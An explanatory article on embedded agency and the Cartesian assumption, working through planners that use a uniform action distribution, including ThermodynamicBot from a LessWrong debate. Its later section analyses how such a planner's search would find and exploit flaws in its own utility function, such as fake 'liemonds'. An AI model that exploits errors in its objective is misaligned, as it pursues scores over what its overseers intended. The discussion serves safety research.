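# Embedded agency and the Cartesian assumption: planning with a world model that is told how the agent will act

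## World models, action distributions and the boundary around the agent

Embedded agency, a topic in the theory of artificial intelligence and in decision theory, concerns agents that are part of the world they model and act on, as people and robots are. Most formal theories of rational choice instead make the Cartesian assumption, which is that the agent is outside the modelled world and interacts with it only through fixed action and observation channels. The name alludes to Descartes, who took mind and matter to be separate substances.

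The assumption matters when an agent plans with a predictive model. A forecast usually requires some account of what the agent will do, but the agent has not decided yet. One shortcut is to give the model an assumed distribution over actions, for instance one in which every available action is equally likely. The agent then plans, finds that some actions lead to better results, and takes those, so its behaviour no longer matches the assumed distribution. This mismatch can be harmless or can ruin the forecast, depending on what the agent asked the model to predict and how the world responds to the agent.

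### A history as a product

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In each turn, the agent acts and then observes something. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) writes a history of $m$ turns as the sequence $h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m$ of actions and observations.

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A world model, $\mu$, is a probability model that gives the chances of each observation, given a history and the agent's actions. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines policies and environments as functions of these two kinds, and the pair together induces a distribution over histories:

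$$P_\pi(h_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The probability of a history is a product with two factors per turn, one for the action and one for the observation. Suppose an agent opens a door with probability 0.8, and the room behind it is lit half the time. The history "open, lit" then has probability 0.4. If the agent opens the door only half the time, the probability drops to 0.25, even though the rooms are the same. For the same reason, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, indexes expected values by the policy.

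The world model supplies only the observation terms. Leike warns that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts (observations together with rewards), though the vertical bar in $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ can look like ordinary conditioning within such a distribution. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about engineering practice in control and reinforcement learning, where the agent stays outside the probability model and an action is an index that selects one distribution from a family.

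Questions about whole histories therefore require another source for the action probabilities. The planner can supply an external action distribution, $q$, which assigns probabilities to actions without deriving them from how the agent chooses. Or the agent can have a self-model, the part of its beliefs that predicts its own actions. A joint model is a single probability model over both actions and observations, so it includes a self-model. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents with joint models in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

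With an external distribution the formula keeps its shape and $q$ takes the place of $\pi$:

$$P_q(h_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} q(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Let $\pi$ now be the actual action distribution, the probabilities with which the agent takes each action after planning, and suppose that $\mu$ is accurate. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels every observation term and leaves the product of the ratios $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})/q(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$. The error therefore comes entirely from the action terms, and it multiplies from turn to turn.

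Giving the world model the agent's policy $\pi$ from the start can be circular, because the agent finds $\pi$ by planning, planning needs the model's predictions, and those predictions may depend on $\pi$. Using an external action distribution avoids this circularity.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use two figures to explain the Cartesian assumption and its failure.

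Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, in full, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. He chooses well by comparing what different inputs would produce and entering the best one. An external action distribution works for Alexei because nothing in the game depends on how he came to press a button.

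Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function to which she can give alternative inputs. Her choice is one more fact about her environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than others that never occur. Demski and Garrabrant say that agents like her lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and their main formal example is AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment.

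Giving Emmy a self-model is hard. One obstacle is size. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of the same work, explains that a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which cannot fit inside the agent's own head. Another obstacle is self-reference. The same text imagines someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map will be wrong. An agent that consults a forecast of its own choice before choosing can end up in the builders' position. An agent that takes its action probabilities from outside never has to forecast itself, which makes the shortcut seem less careless.

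Where the agent ends also depends partly on how we describe it. One formalism, the Cartesian world model, uses environmental states, observations, internal states and actions, connected by four maps. *Execute* takes an environmental state and an action to the next environmental state, *observe* maps that new state to an observation, *orient* updates the agent's internal state, and *decide* picks an action from that internal state. The basic model has only the first three maps, and adding *decide* gives a model that includes a self. Within this formalism, a notebook can be treated as internal state, which *orient* updates, or as part of the environment, which the agent changes by writing and later observes by reading.

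In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that traditional models take agent and environment as primitives with a simple, stable relation between input and output. His alternative makes the choice of boundary explicit. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present a version for philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*. In this version, a frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. Each way of dividing the world into agent and environment gives a different frame. If the agent is a corporation's sales department rather than the whole corporation, for example, the finance department is part of the environment. A frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows, and the agent chooses a row without the frame assigning probabilities to them.

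### Where the shortcut does no harm

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who must choose between the seaside road and the highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. If she thinks the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the seaside road has an expected value of 13/3, or about 4.3, and the highway 5. She can calculate both values without knowing the probability that she will take either road.

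The algebra behind this is short. If the world responds only to the action taken, and the question concerns one action, then

$$P_q(o \mid a) = \frac{q(a)\,\mu(o \mid a)}{q(a)} = \mu(o \mid a)$$

and $q$ drops out. A planner that assumes a fifty-fifty choice and one that assumes 99 to 1 get the same answer.

The calculation only works if $q(a)$ is greater than zero. An agent that already knows it will not take action $a$ assigns it probability zero, and the calculation becomes 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Their five-and-ten problem shows how much trouble this can cause. A crude outside guess has an advantage over accurate self-knowledge here, because a uniform distribution gives every action a nonzero probability.

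The harmless case also includes fixed lists of actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* notes that such a list is a very simple policy, which takes action $a_i$ on turn $i$. An agent that asks about the list has specified every action, so no outside distribution over actions is needed. Plenty of ordinary planning has this form.

### Where it does harm

The cancellation fails, or the agent can't use it, in four cases: when the answer averages over the agent's later actions, when the model infers hidden facts from what the agent does, when other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, or when something else can alter the action.

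**Later actions.** An agent often wants to know how good it would be to start something and leave the remaining choices for later. The standard measure is the value of a policy, which *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines as an expectation over the histories that the policy and the environment generate together. An agent that computes this expectation with $q$ gets the value of behaving like $q$.

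An agent must follow a path with ten junctions. Each junction has three options, only one of them correct, and a single wrong step ends the attempt. A world model that assumes the agent chooses uniformly at random gives success a probability of $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. A controller that knows the path and slips once in a thousand steps succeeds with probability $0.999^{10}$, about 99 per cent, so the forecast is too low by a factor of roughly 58,500. The error comes from the assumption about actions. The model correctly predicts where each option leads, and if it were given the ten correct steps, it would predict certain success.

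Whether the error leads to a bad choice depends on the agent's alternatives. The uniform model still favours the correct first step over a wrong one, because it gives the agent a 1 in 19,683 chance of reaching the end after the correct step and no chance after a wrong one. But suppose the end of the path is worth 100 points and the agent can collect 1 point by turning back at any junction. The uniform model then values entry at less than two thousandths of a point, so the agent turns back and forgoes about 98 points. The same agent would have continued if it had started at the seventh junction, with four steps to go, because the model would have valued continuing at 100/81 points, which is more than 1. The estimate triples with each correct step because the model treats that step as a one-in-three chance, when it is actually a result of the agent's competence.

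A model that has learned from someone else's behaviour may treat actions as evidence about facts it can't observe. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A joint model of the expert's behaviour, without access to the expert's information, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. Given that the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

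This model fails when an agent uses it to act. The agent samples an action, say box 1, and conditions on it as though the expert had chosen it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box $\theta$ given action $a$ is proportional to $P(a \mid \theta)P(\theta)$, and the expert's probability of choosing box 1, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is zero if the prize is in the other box. The model therefore assigns probability one to the prize being in whichever box the agent sampled, although the correct probability is still one half. In this error, called auto-suggestive delusion, the agent treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that the action did not depend on. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the error by the divergence between the informed policy and the uninformed model's action probabilities, which is one bit for the two boxes.

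Ortega and colleagues propose treating the agent's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which removes the term $P(a \mid \theta)$ and leaves the belief about the boxes unchanged. In effect, this restores the Cartesian treatment of actions. The harm here therefore comes from using an outside distribution that belonged to a better-informed actor, and a uniform distribution would not cause it. The opposite mistake is to ignore the evidence that past actions provide. A forgetful agent that finds itself carrying an umbrella may reasonably infer that it saw rain earlier, but a model that treats its past actions as random noise does not allow that inference. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when the agent can observe the hidden fact directly.

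**Dependence on the policy.** Demski and Garrabrant observe that a world larger than the agent may contain copies of it. The standard case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Suppose a planner assumes that its own program and its twin's each pick at random, independently of each other. It then expects the twin to cooperate half the time whatever it does itself, so it expects 3 points from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. The planner therefore defects, but its twin runs the same program and also defects, so each gets 1 point.

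Decision theorists disagree about what the planner should have done. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal consequences, it should defect. Under evidential decision theory, its choice counts as evidence about what the twin will do, so it should cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that embedded agents should reason in this second way. Demski and Garrabrant leave the question open, saying the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". The forecast of 3 points is wrong under either theory, because the observation term $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ has a hidden dependence on $\pi$, and the planner filled it in from $q$. A rival who had studied the agent's habits would create the same dependence without being a copy.

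The product formula assumes that the world receives the action the agent selects. This is not guaranteed for Emmy, who lacks well-defined output channels. A motor can wear out, or an operator can override a command. If a fault replaces the agent's choice with a wrong one with probability 0.1 at each junction of the ten-step path, even a controller that always selects correctly gets through only about 35 per cent of the time. A perfect self-model of the agent's selections would not account for these failures.

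Faults that occur at a steady rate are easy to model. The modeller treats them as part of the environment and lets $a$ stand for the selected action, and the cancellation holds again. Interference that responds to the agent is harder. If an operator steps in only after seeing which door the robot is heading for, the chance of an override varies with the policy. Emmy's case is harder still, because she can rewrite the program that will select her next action. MIRI describes AIXI as treating the environment as if it had a slot into which the agent fits. Emmy's environment has no such slot, and a forecast of her actions has to include the machinery that chooses them.

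## ThermodynamicBot: sampling futures with a uniform distribution over actions

ThermodynamicBot is a simple planner whose action distribution is explicit and supplied from outside. It comes from a debate on LessWrong, an online forum, over the question *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* A property is adversarially robust if it survives a deliberate search for ways to break it. The debate dates from 2023 or later, since the question mentions ChatGPT's 100 million users. One participant argued that an agent's own planner would carry out such a search, and proposed ThermodynamicBot as a concrete design to argue about.

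The agent has a detailed world model that assigns probabilities to possible futures. It samples one complete history from the model, with better histories much more likely to be drawn, and takes the action in that history. In the proposal, the agent acts only once per episode for simplicity, but that action can come from an exponentially large set, such as all plans of a certain length.

The proposer gave the world model a uniform distribution over the agent's actions and called this a "Cartesian hack", acknowledging in the same comment that the agent's real actions would lean towards those likely to bring higher utility. The proposer argued that because the agent shuts down and loses its state after deciding, any trace of its reasoning looks like thermal noise to the rest of the world, and no world model can be expected to treat thermal noise as anything but random.

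That removes several of the dangers of an external distribution. There are no later actions to forecast, and a uniform distribution carries no information about hidden facts, so the agent can't mistake its own choice for evidence about those facts. But the assumption of thermal noise also rules out anything in the world that responds to how the agent chooses. It fails for a planner with a twin in the next room, because the twin's choice is not noise. Even if the justification holds, ThermodynamicBot makes two mistakes, and only one of them comes from the uniform distribution.

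### Putting the world model back into the formula

The proposer wrote the probability of sampling a history $h$ as

$$P(h) = \frac{\exp(U(h)/T)}{\sum_{h'} \exp(U(h')/T)}$$

where $U(h)$ is the utility that the agent assigns to the history and $T$ is a small number that plays the part of temperature. In physics, a system at a given temperature is exponentially less likely to be in a state the more energy that state has, and here high utility takes the place of low energy. One extra point of utility multiplies a history's weight by $e^{1/T}$. At $T = 0.2$ that is a factor of about 148, and at $T = 0.5$ about 7.4.

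This formula leaves out the world model's probabilities, so two histories with equal utility get equal probability even if one is far less likely than the other under the world model. Suppose a safe action always pays 1 point, and a gamble pays 2 points if it wins and nothing if it loses. At $T = 0.2$, the printed formula gives the history in which the gamble wins a probability of 99.3 per cent, whether the gamble wins one time in ten or one time in a million.

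The proposer can't have meant this. An action distribution "for the world model to use when sampling" would have no place in the formula, and a later comment in the LessWrong thread describes adding terms for $\exp(U(h)/T)$ to a model that already has probabilities of its own. The intended distribution is therefore

$$P(h) = \frac{P_q(h)\,\exp(U(h)/T)}{\sum_{h'} P_q(h')\,\exp(U(h')/T)}, \qquad P_q(h) = q(a)\,\mu(o \mid a)$$

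with $q$ the uniform distribution over actions and $\mu$ the world model, as before. The utility term reweights what the model would have predicted for an agent that acted at random.

Adding up the histories that contain a given action $a$ gives the probability that the agent takes it:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{q(a)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\exp(U/T) \mid a]}{\sum_{a'} q(a')\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\exp(U/T) \mid a']}$$

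The actual probability of an action is its external probability times the expected value of $\exp(U/T)$ given that action, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Utility biases the actions through this expected value. When $q$ is uniform, it cancels, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the ratio of their expected values.

The agent takes the action in the history it has sampled, so the sampled histories contain its actions with the right frequency. The reweighting thus corrects the uniform distribution over actions, but it also changes the probabilities of the observations. Among sampled histories that contain action $a$, the outcome $o$ has probability proportional to $\mu(o \mid a)\exp(U/T)$, whereas an accurate forecast would use $\mu(o \mid a)$ alone.

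### Optimism about chance

If the gamble in the earlier choice wins with probability 0.1, its expected payoff is 0.2 points, against 1 for the safe action. At $T = 0.2$, the safe action has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148, and the gamble has a weight of $0.1 \times e^{10} + 0.9 \times e^0$, or about 2,204. ThermodynamicBot therefore gambles about 94 per cent of the time. The gamble wins in 99.96 per cent of the sampled futures that contain it.

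The agent expects about 1.94 points on average from its sampled futures but gets about 0.25. Tossing a coin between the two actions would have earned it 0.6, so planning leaves it worse off than the random behaviour it started from.

This happens because the planner reasons backwards from success. It infers what probably happened given that things turned out well, and in most histories that turned out very well, somebody gambled and won. The inference is correct, just as it is correct to infer that a lottery millionaire almost certainly bought a ticket. The mistake is to use it as advice, because the agent can choose to gamble but can't control the outcome. Sequence models that generate actions conditioned on a high score can make the same mistake.

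Changing $q$ would not stop the planner from expecting to win almost every time it gambled, because $q$ cancels from the probability of an outcome given an action. With only two actions, some lopsided $q$ would still reduce the gamble's share.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem either. The planner is indifferent between the two actions when $e^{1/T} = 9$, or $T \approx 0.455$, and favours the safe action above that temperature. But a high temperature also makes it less sensitive to utility of any kind, so its choices drift back towards fifty-fifty. Although the safe action is plainly better, the planner chooses it at most 62.5 per cent of the time, when $T$ is about 0.91.

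### Holding the world's probabilities fixed

Control as inference, a family of methods that treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference, has a fix for this. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) relates such inference to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent is credited for both reward and keeping its actions varied. The two are equivalent under exact inference if the world is deterministic, but if the world involves chance, the equivalence requires variational inference, which means choosing the best approximation to a target distribution from a restricted family.

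The restriction is what cures the optimism. Take ThermodynamicBot's reweighted distribution $P$ as the target, and allow only approximations of the form $\pi(a)\mu(o \mid a)$. The planner may then adjust the action probabilities as it likes, but the world's probabilities stay as they are. The usual measure of how far an approximation is from its target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between them. Here the term $\mu(o \mid a)$ appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels, which leaves

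$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[U \mid a]}{T}\right] + \ln Z$$

where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator of $P$ and does not depend on $\pi$. The expression is smallest when

$$\pi(a) \propto q(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[U \mid a]}{T}\right)$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that the average is now inside the exponential. The planner computes an action's average value and then exponentiates it, so a rare high payoff counts only in proportion to its probability. The gamble's weight falls from 2,204 to $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.7, while the safe action's weight stays at 148.

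| How the agent chooses, at $T = 0.2$ | Share of gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.60 |
| ThermodynamicBot | 94% | 0.25 |
| ThermodynamicBot with the world's probabilities held fixed | 2% | 0.99 |

If each action has only one possible outcome, the average of the exponential equals the exponential of the average, so the two planners behave identically. This agrees with Levine's result for deterministic worlds.

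ThermodynamicBot is appealing because it plans with a general-purpose world model. It adds a preference for good histories to the model, draws a sample, and reads off the action. But the repaired planner can no longer treat every variable alike, because someone has to tell it which variables it controls and which belong to the world. This brings back the boundary between agent and environment, which may not be obvious for an embedded agent.

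*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a "clear and simple shortcoming" in Levine's framing and recommends a modified method called K-learning. The paper treats reinforcement learning as the problem of controlling an unknown system, so the agent has to make statistical inferences about the system while it acts. An agent with many decisions ahead of it may therefore benefit from trying an unpromising action just to learn more. ThermodynamicBot acts once and shuts down, so it can't use anything it might learn.

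### The charge for precise control

The second mistake does come from the uniform distribution, and the repair does not fix it. It occurs when a good result depends on getting many things exactly right.

Suppose a plan consists of $k$ moves with $b$ options each, and only one sequence succeeds. Under the uniform distribution that sequence has probability $b^{-k}$. If success is worth $R$ and failure nothing, the weight of attempting the plan is close to $b^{-k}\exp(R/T)$. To put this on the same scale as utility, take the logarithm and multiply by $T$:

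$$T \ln\!\left(b^{-k}\, e^{R/T}\right) = R - T\,k \ln b$$

The planner therefore values the plan at about $T k \ln b$ less than it is worth.

On the ten-step path, with three options at each junction, the penalty at $T = 0.5$ is $0.5 \times 10 \times \ln 3$, or about 5.5 points. If the end of the path is worth 10, the planner values the path at about 4.5. Suppose the agent can also take a road that is worth 9 however it moves. That road has no penalty, because every sequence of moves succeeds, so the planner takes the path only about once in 8,000 attempts.

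The only uncertainty in this example is about the agent's own moves. The agent knows the way and carries out exactly the moves in the history it samples, so the 5.5-point penalty is for a risk of stumbling that does not exist. The exponential weighting still recovers much of the value lost in a plain average over random moves, which would value the path at almost nothing.

The correct sequence is about 7.4 times as likely as any single sequence on the easy road. But only one sequence leads to the 10 points, while 59,049 lead to the 9, so together those are far more likely. In general, the planner favours results that it can reach in many ways over results that it can reach in few.

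This makes its behaviour depend on how the designer lists the actions, because a distribution is uniform only relative to a particular list. Suppose two buttons each give 1 point, and the designer counts pressing the second with each of nine fingers as nine separate actions. The agent now presses the second button nine times out of ten, although nothing about the buttons has changed. Its behaviour also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the designer splits each step of the ten-step path in two, and the agent must again pick the right one of three options at each of the twenty steps, the penalty doubles to 11 points. That is more than the reward, and the planner values the attempt at less than a tenth of a point.

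The repaired planner pays the same charge. Over several turns it works backwards from the end, with $V(h)$ for the value of standing at the end of history $h$ and $Q(h,a)$ for the value of then taking action $a$:

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid h,a)\,V(hao), \qquad V(h) = T \ln \sum_a q(a \mid h)\,\exp(Q(h,a)/T)$$

At the end of an episode, $V$ equals the utility. The first equation averages over what the world might do and holds the world's probabilities fixed. The second combines the agent's options. At a junction with three options and one right answer, it subtracts $T \ln 3$, or about 0.55 points at $T = 0.5$. Ten such junctions reduce a reward of 10 to 4.5.

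### Towards zero temperature

The penalty for control is proportional to $T$, so lowering the temperature seems to solve the problem. On the ten-step path, the planner prefers the 10 points to the 9 that require no control once $T$ drops below about 0.091. At $T = 0.01$, the penalty is only a tenth of a point.

For the original ThermodynamicBot, this fixes one error but makes the other as bad as it can be. As $T$ approaches 0, the value $T \ln \mathbb{E}_\mu[\exp(U/T) \mid a]$ approaches the utility of the best possible outcome of action $a$, however unlikely that outcome is. At $T = 0.05$ the agent already prefers the gamble to the safe point by a factor of almost 50 million. In the limit it would give up a guaranteed 1.99 points for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 2 points, even if losing gave it 0.

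Reducing one error requires raising the temperature and reducing the other requires lowering it, so no temperature eliminates both. Holding the world's probabilities fixed removes this conflict. If $q$ gives every action some probability, then as $T$ approaches 0 the repaired planner settles on the action with the highest expected utility. In this limit, $q$ matters only for breaking ties, and the Cartesian shortcut is harmless again.

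One could try to remove the mismatch between assumed and actual actions by giving the planner its actual distribution as the new $q$ and repeating. For the repaired planner, $n$ rounds of this are exactly equivalent to dividing the temperature by $n$. At $T = 0.5$, the ten-step path overtakes the effortless 9 on the sixth round. For the original planner, the feedback reinforces the optimism. In the gambling example, each round multiplies the odds on the gamble by about 15, so two rounds bring them to 220 to 1. The mismatch does eventually disappear, since an agent that always gambles and assumes that it always gambles is consistent, but gambling is the wrong action. If the starting distribution gives an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero however many rounds are run.

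### Passive dynamics and the price of deliberation

Exponential weighting is older than ThermodynamicBot. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* describes inference over exponentiated rewards as a continuation of Emanuel Todorov's 2009 work in optimal control. Todorov starts from a system's passive dynamics, the probabilities of moving from state to state when nobody controls it. A controller can change these probabilities but incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controlled and the passive dynamics. The best controlled probability of a next state is then proportional to its passive probability times an exponential of how good that state is.

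ThermodynamicBot's $P_q$, the behaviour of the world around an agent that acts at random, plays the same role as Todorov's passive dynamics. The one large difference is that Todorov's controller can shift the probability of any transition that the passive dynamics allow, if it accepts a penalty. Under that assumption, the sampled futures are not too optimistic.

The gamble shows what goes wrong without the assumption. At $T = 0.2$ ThermodynamicBot values the gamble at $0.2 \times \ln 2{,}204$, or 1.54 points. This is exactly what the gamble would be worth to someone who could raise the chance of winning from 10 to 99.96 per cent by giving up 0.46 points. A driver on a gusty road can do something similar, since the more effort she puts into steering, the less likely she is to drift off the road. A gambler at an honest table cannot change the odds, but ThermodynamicBot plans as if it could.

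Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun bring the exponential rule into decision theory through free energy, a quantity from physics that sets a system's energy against its disorder. Their decision-maker has a default way of behaving, $q$, and chooses a new distribution $\pi$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - T \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

The second term penalises departures from the default, and $T$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is the exponential rule. This is the same optimisation that produced the repaired planner, with the sign reversed and everything multiplied by $T$, but the interpretation differs. In the forum debate, $q$ is an assumption the world model needs. For Ortega and Braun, it is what the decision-maker would do without thinking, and the penalty represents the information processing needed to do better.

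On this reading, the 5.5 points deducted from the ten-step path represent the effort of working out ten exact moves, and an agent with little time to think might be right to take the effortless 9. Whether the deduction is an error therefore depends on whether the agent really loses those points by deliberating. ThermodynamicBot doesn't, since it receives the full 10 points if it follows the path, and its designer chose $T$ as a setting for the sampler, with no connection to the effort of computation. Defending the deduction would require measuring the effort of deliberation and setting $T$ to match.

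### Can an agent compute this?

The critic in the LessWrong thread objected that an agent can't work this way, "at least not an embedded one". To sample a history in proportion to its exponentiated utility, the agent has to know the utility of every other history, and it has evaluated none of them before it starts. The critic meant that an agent has to run computations to find out its own utilities, but the proposer first thought the objection was about the boundary between agent and world, and introduced the Cartesian hack in reply.

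The proposer answered with a procedure that computes $U(h)$ and $\exp(U(h)/T)$ for every possible history, adds up the exponentials to get $Z$, and divides each exponential by $Z$. The procedure is finite and involves no self-reference. This remains true when the world model is restored, which adds one multiplication per history.

The best argument for sampling futures with a uniform distribution over actions is that it makes the calculation possible, even though the distribution is inaccurate. With this distribution, the planner doesn't need its own policy as an input, which would be circular.

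The sum $Z$, which physicists call the partition function, is finite but hard to compute, since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The proposer conceded this and pointed to special cases. One is a world model written as a factor graph, which represents a large probability distribution as a product of small functions, each involving only a few variables. If the graph has no loops, an algorithm called belief propagation can compute the sum quickly by passing partial results along the graph.

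The ten-step path shows how. A direct calculation at $T = 0.5$ adds up 59,049 sequences. But let $z_j$ be the average weight from junction $j$ onwards. One option in three leads on and two end in failure, with a weight of $e^0 = 1$, so

$$z_j = \tfrac{1}{3}\,z_{j+1} + \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad z_{11} = e^{20}$$

Ten small steps from the end of the path to its start give the same answer as the full sum.

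To fix this, the proposer suggests adding a few factors for $\exp(U(h)/T)$ to the graph and running belief propagation as usual. This works if utility is a sum of local terms, such as a payment at each junction. If utility depends on the history as a whole, as most human judgements of how things went probably do, its factor connects every variable to every other, and belief propagation is no longer efficient. Even when it is efficient, belief propagation performs exact inference on the enlarged graph, so it produces the same optimism wherever chance is involved. The proposer's other version replaces the graph with a neural network trained to approximate the whole calculation.

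### A search that finds the errors in the utility function

The debate was about safety, and the two sides partly agreed about ThermodynamicBot. The thread's running example is an agent trained to value diamonds. Its utility function is right in ordinary cases but gives full marks to "liemonds", imaginary fakes that are much easier to mass-produce. The proposer expected a capable planner to discover liemonds because they offer a far higher score. The critic replied that an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. But the critic accepted that ThermodynamicBot's utility function would have to withstand adversarial search, since the agent in effect uses it to evaluate every possible history.

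The formula shows how strong the pressure is. Suppose that $U$ overrates one history by 5 points, that this history has a probability of one in a billion under $P_q$, and that all other histories have about the same utility. At $T = 0.2$, the exponential multiplies the overrated history's weight by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. It then outweighs all the other histories combined by about 72 to 1, so the agent's next sample is almost certain to be the overrated one.

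The critic preferred an agent that learns to generate histories like those that went well before, draws a limited number of them, and picks the one with the best score. As an analogy, the critic imagined a program that draws 10,000 pictures from a generator trained on natural photographs and keeps the five that a fallible face detector scores highest. The critic would bet that all five show faces, even though the detector would score some patterns of meaningless pixels higher. Picking the best of 10,000 samples makes any one history at most 10,000 times more likely, so a history with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn is chosen at most once in 100,000 decisions on average.

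In the terms used here, the critic keeps an external distribution but learns it from experience instead of making it uniform. That would also reduce the penalty for precise control on any path the agent has taken before, but it limits how far the agent can improve on its past. The proposer estimated the selection pressure at about 14 bits (the base-two logarithm of 10,000 is a little over 13), and said the scheme is safe only while it takes more bits than that to get a misleading history out of the generator. The proposer expected that rewarding the generator itself for high utility would teach it to produce such histories.

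The critic and the proposer did not settle whether capable agents will plan anything like ThermodynamicBot does. The critic thought that searching all plans was wasteful as well as fragile, and quoted another forum member, TurnTrout, who argued against planners that maximise over every possibility. The proposer answered that an agent that cuts its search short to save time has no guarantee that the plans it skips are the dangerous ones, and that better training would make a neural world model better at finding good and bad plans alike. This answer is convincing against cutting the search short at random. It is less convincing against the learned generator, which leaves out unfamiliar plans on purpose, though some of those plans will be good.

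The planner's two errors also affect how easily a mistake in $U$ can mislead it. A history can have a probability of one in a billion because the world hardly ever produces it, or because an agent acting at random would hardly ever choose the plan that leads to it. In the first case, holding the world's probabilities fixed removes nearly all the danger, because overrating the history by 5 points then adds only five billionths of a point to the action's expected utility. In the second case, this repair does nothing, and the agent's only protection is the penalty for precise control. At $T = 0.2$, the penalty for a one-in-a-billion plan is about 4.1 points, so the agent would not choose the plan if $U$ overrated the history by 3 points, but would if $U$ overrated it by 5. Lowering the temperature so that the agent will walk the ten-step path removes that protection.

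## Planners whose imagined later moves are not the ones they make

ThermodynamicBot acts once and shuts down, so unlike most agents, it never has to predict its own later decisions. A chess program choosing a move needs some idea of how the rest of the game will go, and it can use a common method called a rollout. The planner makes a candidate move in its world model, lets a simple stand-in policy choose every later move, and records the result. It does this many times for each candidate and plays the one with the best average result. On its next turn, it starts again with new rollouts.

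These planners often model their own later moves as drawn uniformly at random from the available moves, so they average over futures full of moves they would never make.

### Why a poor stand-in still helps

Let $\rho$ be the stand-in policy. $V^\rho(h)$ is the expected total reward from following $\rho$ after history $h$, and $Q^\rho(h,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ first and following $\rho$ after that. The planner $\pi$ takes the action with the highest $Q^\rho$ on every turn. If the model is accurate and the averages are exact, then

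$$V^\pi(h) \;\ge\; \max_a Q^\rho(h,a) \;\ge\; V^\rho(h)$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $V^\rho(h)$ is an average of the values $Q^\rho(h,a)$, weighted by the stand-in's probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest term. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) uses the same step for Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to predict its own actions.

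The left-hand inequality follows by working backwards from the last turn. On that turn there are no later moves, so the planner gets exactly $\max_a Q^\rho$. Now suppose that the result holds for every history one turn longer than $h$. Let $a^*$ be the planner's choice at $h$, $r$ the reward that follows and $h'$ the longer history. Then

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r + V^\pi(h') \mid h, a^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[r + V^\rho(h') \mid h, a^*] = \max_a Q^\rho(h,a)$$

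The planner forecasts that its expected return will be $\max_a Q^\rho(h,a)$. This forecast is at least the return that the imagined policy $\rho$ would get, and at most the return that the planner will actually get. The planner therefore does at least as well as the policy it imagines, though it may underestimate its own return.

A planner at the seventh junction of the ten-step path has four steps left to reach the 100 points at the end. To evaluate the correct step, it imagines a stand-in making the three remaining moves at random. The stand-in would finish the path one time in 27, so the planner forecasts 3.7 points. That forecast leads it to take the correct step, and it chooses correctly at the later junctions for the same reason, so it receives all 100 points.

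The guarantee is modest, though. If turning back is worth 1 point, the planner still turns back at the first junction, because one correct step followed by nine random ones is worth almost nothing on average. Turning back is better than moving at random, but it gives up 99 points. The proof also assumes that the world responds only to the planner's moves, so it doesn't cover a rival who has studied the planner's habits.

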